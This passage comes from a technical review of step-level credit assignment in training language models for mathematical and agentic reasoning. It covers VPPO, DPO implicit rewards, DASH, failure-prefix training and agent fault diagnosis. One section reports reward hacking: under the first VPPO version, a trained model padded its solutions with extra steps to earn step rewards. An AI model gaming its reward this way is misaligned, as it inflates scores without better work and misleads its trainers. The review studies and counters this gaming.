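where $r_t^*$ is the token's true reward and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the noise in its measured reward. Nobody knows the true reward, so a small network sets the weight using the size of the model's own implicit reward, along with the reference model's uncertainty at that position. If the implicit reward is large on the wrong token, the weighting can amplify the mistake. The better AlpacaEval scores show that the weights are useful for chat, but not that they fall on errors.

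Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report much better error location, with an accuracy of up to 86.1%. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. The paper's token scores come from a separate critic, so the result is weak evidence about DPO's implicit reward. The critic learns to distinguish good reasoning from bad using expert solutions and the model's own attempts. Attempts that reach the expert's answer count as good and the rest as bad, and the researchers add deliberately corrupted expert solutions to the bad examples. Both classes therefore contain text from both the expert and the model, which makes it harder for the critic to rely on style.

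The 86.1% is the best result, not an average, and isn't comparable to an F1 score on ProcessBench. It would also mean less if the test errors came from the same kind of corruption as the training examples, since the critic could have learned to recognise the corruption. Fanconi and colleagues trained the critic on whole solutions, so when it scores every token, the sound beginning of a failed attempt gets the same "bad" label as the error itself. As in Full-Step-DPO, correcting this depends on similar beginnings also appearing in successful attempts.

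A comparable test for DPO would train one base model on hybrid pairs in one run and on independent pairs in another. One could then compute the implicit reward of each step in solutions with marked errors and count how often the largest drop falls on the first error. The count needs a baseline because errors are often already improbable under the reference model. If picking the step that is least likely under that model locates the first error just as often, preference training has added nothing to the model's ability to locate errors.

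## Rewarding the steps before the first error

Training on labels alone rarely teaches a model to locate the first error reliably, but a training method can get the location from another source. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes VPPO, a reinforcement learning method for mathematics that uses a process reward model to find the first error in each failed solution. Training then gives the steps before the error more credit than the error and the steps after it. VPPO does not use preference pairs, but it shows what a model gains when its training signal depends explicitly on where the error is.

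Failed solutions often start with correct steps. Of 3,000 that Liu and colleagues sampled during training, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and on average the first 34% of the steps were correct. The researchers also had the model continue from such openings on AIME 2025, a contest with 30 problems. On eight problems, all 32 original attempts had failed but at least one continuation succeeded. The larger number of tries weakens this evidence. The model got 32 tries from every opening, which can add up to about a thousand on a problem.

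### Credit for each step

GRPO scores each response 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, then subtracts the average score of the responses sampled for the same problem. Every token in the response gets the result as its credit. Positive credit raises a token's probability and negative credit lowers it.

VPPO adds a smaller reward $\alpha$, set to 0.5, at the end of a failed response's sound opening. A token's credit counts only rewards that come at or after it, so before any averaging, token $t$ of response $i$ gets

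$$A_{i,t}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if response } i \text{ is right}\\ \alpha & \text{if response } i \text{ is wrong and } t \text{ lies in its rewarded opening}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

VPPO then averages this over the tokens of each response, averages the results over the group, and subtracts that number from every token's credit.

Suppose the problem asks for the sum of the positive divisors of 60. A failed solution factors 60 as $2^2\cdot3\cdot5$, writes the sum as $(1+2+4)(1+3)(1+5)$, and works out the first bracket as 7. In step four it works out the second bracket as 4 but the third as 5 instead of 6. In step five it multiplies and gets 140 instead of 168. If the five steps are equally long, the average credit in this response is $0.5\times 3/5=0.3$. The table shows the final credit in a group of eight responses whose failures all follow this pattern.

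| Tokens | 0 right, GRPO | 0 right, VPPO | 1 right, GRPO | 1 right, VPPO | 4 right, GRPO | 4 right, VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right responses | – | – | +0.88 | +0.61 | +0.50 | +0.35 |
| Failed, steps 1–3 | 0 | +0.20 | −0.13 | +0.11 | −0.50 | −0.15 |
| Failed, steps 4–5 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.13 | −0.39 | −0.50 | −0.65 |

(GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which rescales its columns but doesn't separate one step from another.)

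When every response in a group fails, GRPO gets no training signal from the group, but VPPO still gives the sound steps more credit than the rest. The credit for sound steps is negative when half the responses are right, and in this example it is already negative when three of the eight are. VPPO then only penalizes the sound steps less than the others. For one model, which had already been trained to follow instructions, Liu and colleagues replaced these negative values with zero.

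GRPO sends conflicting signals when right and wrong responses share an opening, but the effect is mild. If all eight responses begin with the same three steps, GRPO's upward and downward pushes on those steps cancel exactly, much as a shared opening cancels in DPO. Under VPPO, they don't cancel. With four responses right and four wrong, the net credit on the shared steps is $4\times0.35-4\times0.15=+0.8$, so the model learns to repeat the opening.

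The opening ends just before the step that the process reward model marks as the first error. On 1,700 failed solutions with human labels, the model marked the correct step in 63% of cases, an earlier step in 25%, a later step in 7%, and no error in the remaining 5%. Marking a later step is worse because it rewards a mistake, whereas marking an earlier one only withholds the reward from some sound steps. Liu and colleagues set the detection threshold with this in mind, and when the model detects no error, no part of the failed solution gets the extra reward.

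### What the location added

The table gives average accuracy in percent on eight sets of mathematics problems. VPPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so the fairer comparison is with the version of GRPO that also omits this step.

| Model | Before | GRPO | GRPO, undivided | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.2 | 33.7 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.8 | 36.6 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
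| Qwen3-4B | 37.1 | 42.9 | 43.3 | 44.8 |

VPPO has a small but consistent advantage over undivided GRPO, scoring 1.0 to 1.5 points higher on all three models. More than two-thirds of the 8B model's lead over ordinary GRPO comes from one contest, HMMT February 2025. VPPO also helped when models had many tries at the AIME problems. The 8B model solved 59.9% of them at least once in 128 tries, compared with 53.3% after GRPO. This fits the idea that VPPO preserves promising approaches that happened to fail.

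Two other methods also use step judgements but combine them into a single reward for the whole response, and both did worse than GRPO on the two base models. This suggests that credit works better when it is assigned to the steps themselves, though the comparison is weak for one of the two methods. That method gives partial credit for the share of correct steps, but with the settings in the paper's appendix, a failed response never gets more than 0.0001. The method is therefore practically the same as GRPO whenever the group contains a correct response.

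Liu and colleagues also prove that explicit error locations can greatly reduce the number of samples needed in an idealised case. If a problem takes $H$ steps, with two choices at each and only one right path, that number grows roughly like $2^H/H$ with outcome rewards and like $H$ with their rewards. The proof assumes that the detector never makes a mistake.

### Why models wrote more steps

The first version of VPPO rewarded everything before the first error, and the trained model began to split its solutions into many more steps. In one example, it took 26 numbered steps to solve a short problem about linear functions, and steps 6 and 13 stated the same given fact. A model trained with the corrected version solved the same problem in four steps.

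The incentive comes from how the method defines a step. The model numbers its own steps, and the detector accepts or rejects each one whole. Suppose the opening is 300 tokens long and the next step has 80 correct tokens followed by an error. The whole step then counts as faulty. If the model instead puts the 80 tokens in separate steps, they are rewarded along with the opening, and so are the step markers that separate them. Training therefore makes such markers more likely, although the mathematics is unchanged. Restating the problem in a harmless extra step is rewarded in the same way.

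Liu and colleagues countered this by not rewarding the last part of the correct opening. They tested Qwen3-4B-Base with three ways of setting the length of this unrewarded part.

| Rewarded part of a failed solution | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 33.7 |
| Everything before the first error | 34.4 |
| The same, minus a tenth of the response's length | 34.5 |
| The same, minus 200 tokens | 34.9 |
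| The same, minus the length of the problem statement | 35.4 |

With the last of these, the trim, the number of steps stayed far lower during training. The trim changes which tokens get the extra credit. Splitting still lengthens the opening by 80 tokens, so with a trim of 100 tokens, the rewarded part grows from the first 200 tokens to the first 280. But the new markers come after token 300, so they no longer get any credit. Markers early in a solution still do, so the trim weakens the incentive to split but doesn't remove it.

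Raising $\alpha$ to 0.9, so that correct opening steps earned nearly as much reward as a correct answer, lowered accuracy to 33.0%, below GRPO's. Varying $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 made almost no difference.

A hybrid preference pair doesn't create this incentive under plain DPO, because the shared opening cancels out of the loss no matter how many steps it has. Losses that train the model to imitate the opening, such as DPO-Positive, could bring the incentive back.

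A method that rewards correct intermediate answers needed a similar safeguard. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studies solutions that reach the right answer, keep going and end with a wrong one. Its method, DASH, compares each intermediate answer with the known answer, so it needs no process reward model. DASH gives positive credit to text that leads to a right answer and negative credit to text that leads away from it. Models often confirm a right answer several times before abandoning it, and rewarding every confirmation equally would encourage more of them, so DASH reduces the credit with each repetition. Adding DASH raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 57.0% to 57.5% with GRPO and from 58.1% to 59.5% with a variant of GRPO. With the variant, however, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 50.3% to 47.5%.

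### Whether the first error is the right place to cut

A solution may use a valid method that has no realistic chance of solving the problem, yet contain no error until pages later. VPPO then rewards the unhelpful steps before that error. It can also treat good steps as faulty. If a solution contains an error in step two, corrects it in step three and makes a fatal mistake in step nine, VPPO treats everything from step two onwards as faulty, including the correction.

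An alternative is to cut where the solution stops being recoverable, which one can estimate by sampling continuations from different points. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 continuations from each of ten evenly spaced points in failed solutions by Qwen3-4B to AIME 2026 problems. In the examples they show, continuations from early points often succeeded, but at some later point the success rate dropped sharply and stayed low. The researchers did not mark the first error, so the drop may come before, at or well after it.

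They then trained a small network to choose where to cut a failed solution. It tries several paragraph breaks and learns to favour those from which more continuations reach the right answer, so nobody has to label individual steps. At the chosen cut, the system adds the user message "Resolve this concisely." and the model continues. Across four models and six benchmarks, average accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 37.1% for sampling more solutions. The learned cuts also did better than random cuts or starting over.

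Much of this gain may be due to the token limit. A solution and its continuation shared 8,192 tokens, so a late cut left little room to finish, whether or not the text before it contained an error. When Jeon and colleagues tripled the limit, sampling more solutions did as well as or slightly better than their method on the two Qwen3 models they tested, but their method kept a seven-point lead on a third model. The best place to cut therefore depends partly on how many tokens remain, which is unrelated to where the reasoning went wrong.

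### Practice at recovering from a bad opening

VPPO and Step-DPO both teach a model what to write after a sound opening. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) instead start training from openings that tend to lead to failure.

In the divisor problem, a model that starts after step three only has to work out the remaining brackets correctly. If it starts after step four, the text already wrongly gives the last bracket as 5, and the model has to correct it. Kim and colleagues put the opening in the prompt, so training doesn't directly change the opening's probability. The model gets a reward only if it still reaches the right answer.

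When a model has become too good at its training problems, GRPO has little to compare. If the model solves a problem 95% of the time, 16 attempts contain fewer than one failure on average. One experiment addressed this by having the model continue from partway through failed attempts. It used 2,147 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had solved in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts, and one failed attempt was picked for each. Each failed attempt was cut at the point from which about half of the new continuations succeeded, since that mix of right and wrong answers provides the most contrast.

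Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 44.5% after training on problems with the openings of failed attempts included. Training on the same problems without those openings gave 40.7%, so the openings mattered. Training on an equal number of new, harder problems gave 44.0%, which suggests that much of the benefit came from making the task harder. Cutting every failed attempt at a quarter, half or three-quarters of its length gave between 43.9% and 44.3%, so the exact cut point made little difference.

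Kim and colleagues also tested recovery directly. On 131 problems, they had each model continue from the first 30% of one of its own failed or successful attempts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Training | No opening | From a failed attempt | From a successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 38.3 | 70.3 |
| Failed openings | 53.4 | 46.9 | 65.5 |

The trained model recovered from bad openings more often, but it made less use of good ones. It seems to have become more willing to depart from earlier text, whether or not that text was right. The model trained on harder problems lost 16.9 points after a failed opening, more than the untrained model, so practice with bad openings probably teaches something that harder problems don't. But each model continued its own failed openings, so some of the difference could come from the kind of failure each one produced.

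A method that trains only on sound openings avoids this trade-off, but the model may not learn to recover from errors. Mixing sound and flawed openings seems sensible, but Kim and colleagues did not try it. When they added ordinary problems that the model often failed and had it solve them from the beginning, average accuracy fell to 42.3%.

### Where the penalty falls in agent runs

An agent's mistakes are harder to locate because many of its actions are neither right nor wrong by themselves. In *My FAULT*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train agents to diagnose their own runs. After each run, the agent lists its errors, giving a type, a step and an exact quotation for each. A program checks that the quotation appears in that step. The method estimates how harmful each type of error is by comparing successful and failed runs of the same task, then spreads a penalty over the listed steps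 according to those estimates.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulator. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with their method completed 91.0% of 134 unseen tasks. From the same starting model, GRPO reached 71.6%, and GiGPO, which compares runs that pass through the same situation, reached 80.6%. On search tasks of at most four steps, the new method did slightly worse than both. They suggest that locating the error matters less in these tasks because an outcome reward already falls close to the wrong step.

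As a check on where the penalties fell, another language model, Qwen3.8-Max, read 300 failed runs without seeing the penalties and marked the earliest step whose correction would most likely have turned failure into success. The most penalised step was exactly the marked one in 82 runs. Every run had 30 steps, so random picks would have matched in about 10. GiGPO matched in 21 of 300 runs of its own.

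The researchers also ranked the steps in each run by penalty and recorded the rank of the judge's step, allowing an error of one step. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of one divided by this rank. For example, three runs with ranks of 1, 2 and 4 would score $(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14)/3$, or 0.58. The new method scored 0.494, GiGPO 0.303 and a random ranking 0.266.

These results show that the penalties are far from random and that two language models often pick out the same part of a run. They don't show that the chosen step caused the failure, because nobody reran the task with that step changed. The judge's labels are also uncertain, since a second labelling of 48 runs came within one step of the first in only 75% of them. And both models may favour steps that look like mistakes. In one run, the agent searched five places for lettuce and then went back to the fridge, which it had already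 checked. About 82% of the penalty fell on this return, and the judge chose it too. But the agent kept revisiting places it had already searched until it ran out of steps, and all seven other attempts at the task also failed, so a better move there might not have saved the run.

Penalties can also fall on a step that corrects an error. In a successful run, the agent tried three times to heat a tomato without effect, then examined it, found it was still cold and went on to finish the task. The three failed attempts received 89% of the penalty, but the examination received another 10%, although it let the agent recover.

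A direct test would be to replay a failed run up to the step the judge picked, sample different actions there, and count how many of the new runs succeed. The same procedure would then be repeated from the most penalised step and from a random step at a similar point in the run. The random step is a control, because restarting earlier gives the agent more moves to finish the task, just as cutting earlier gave Jeon and colleagues' models more tokens.
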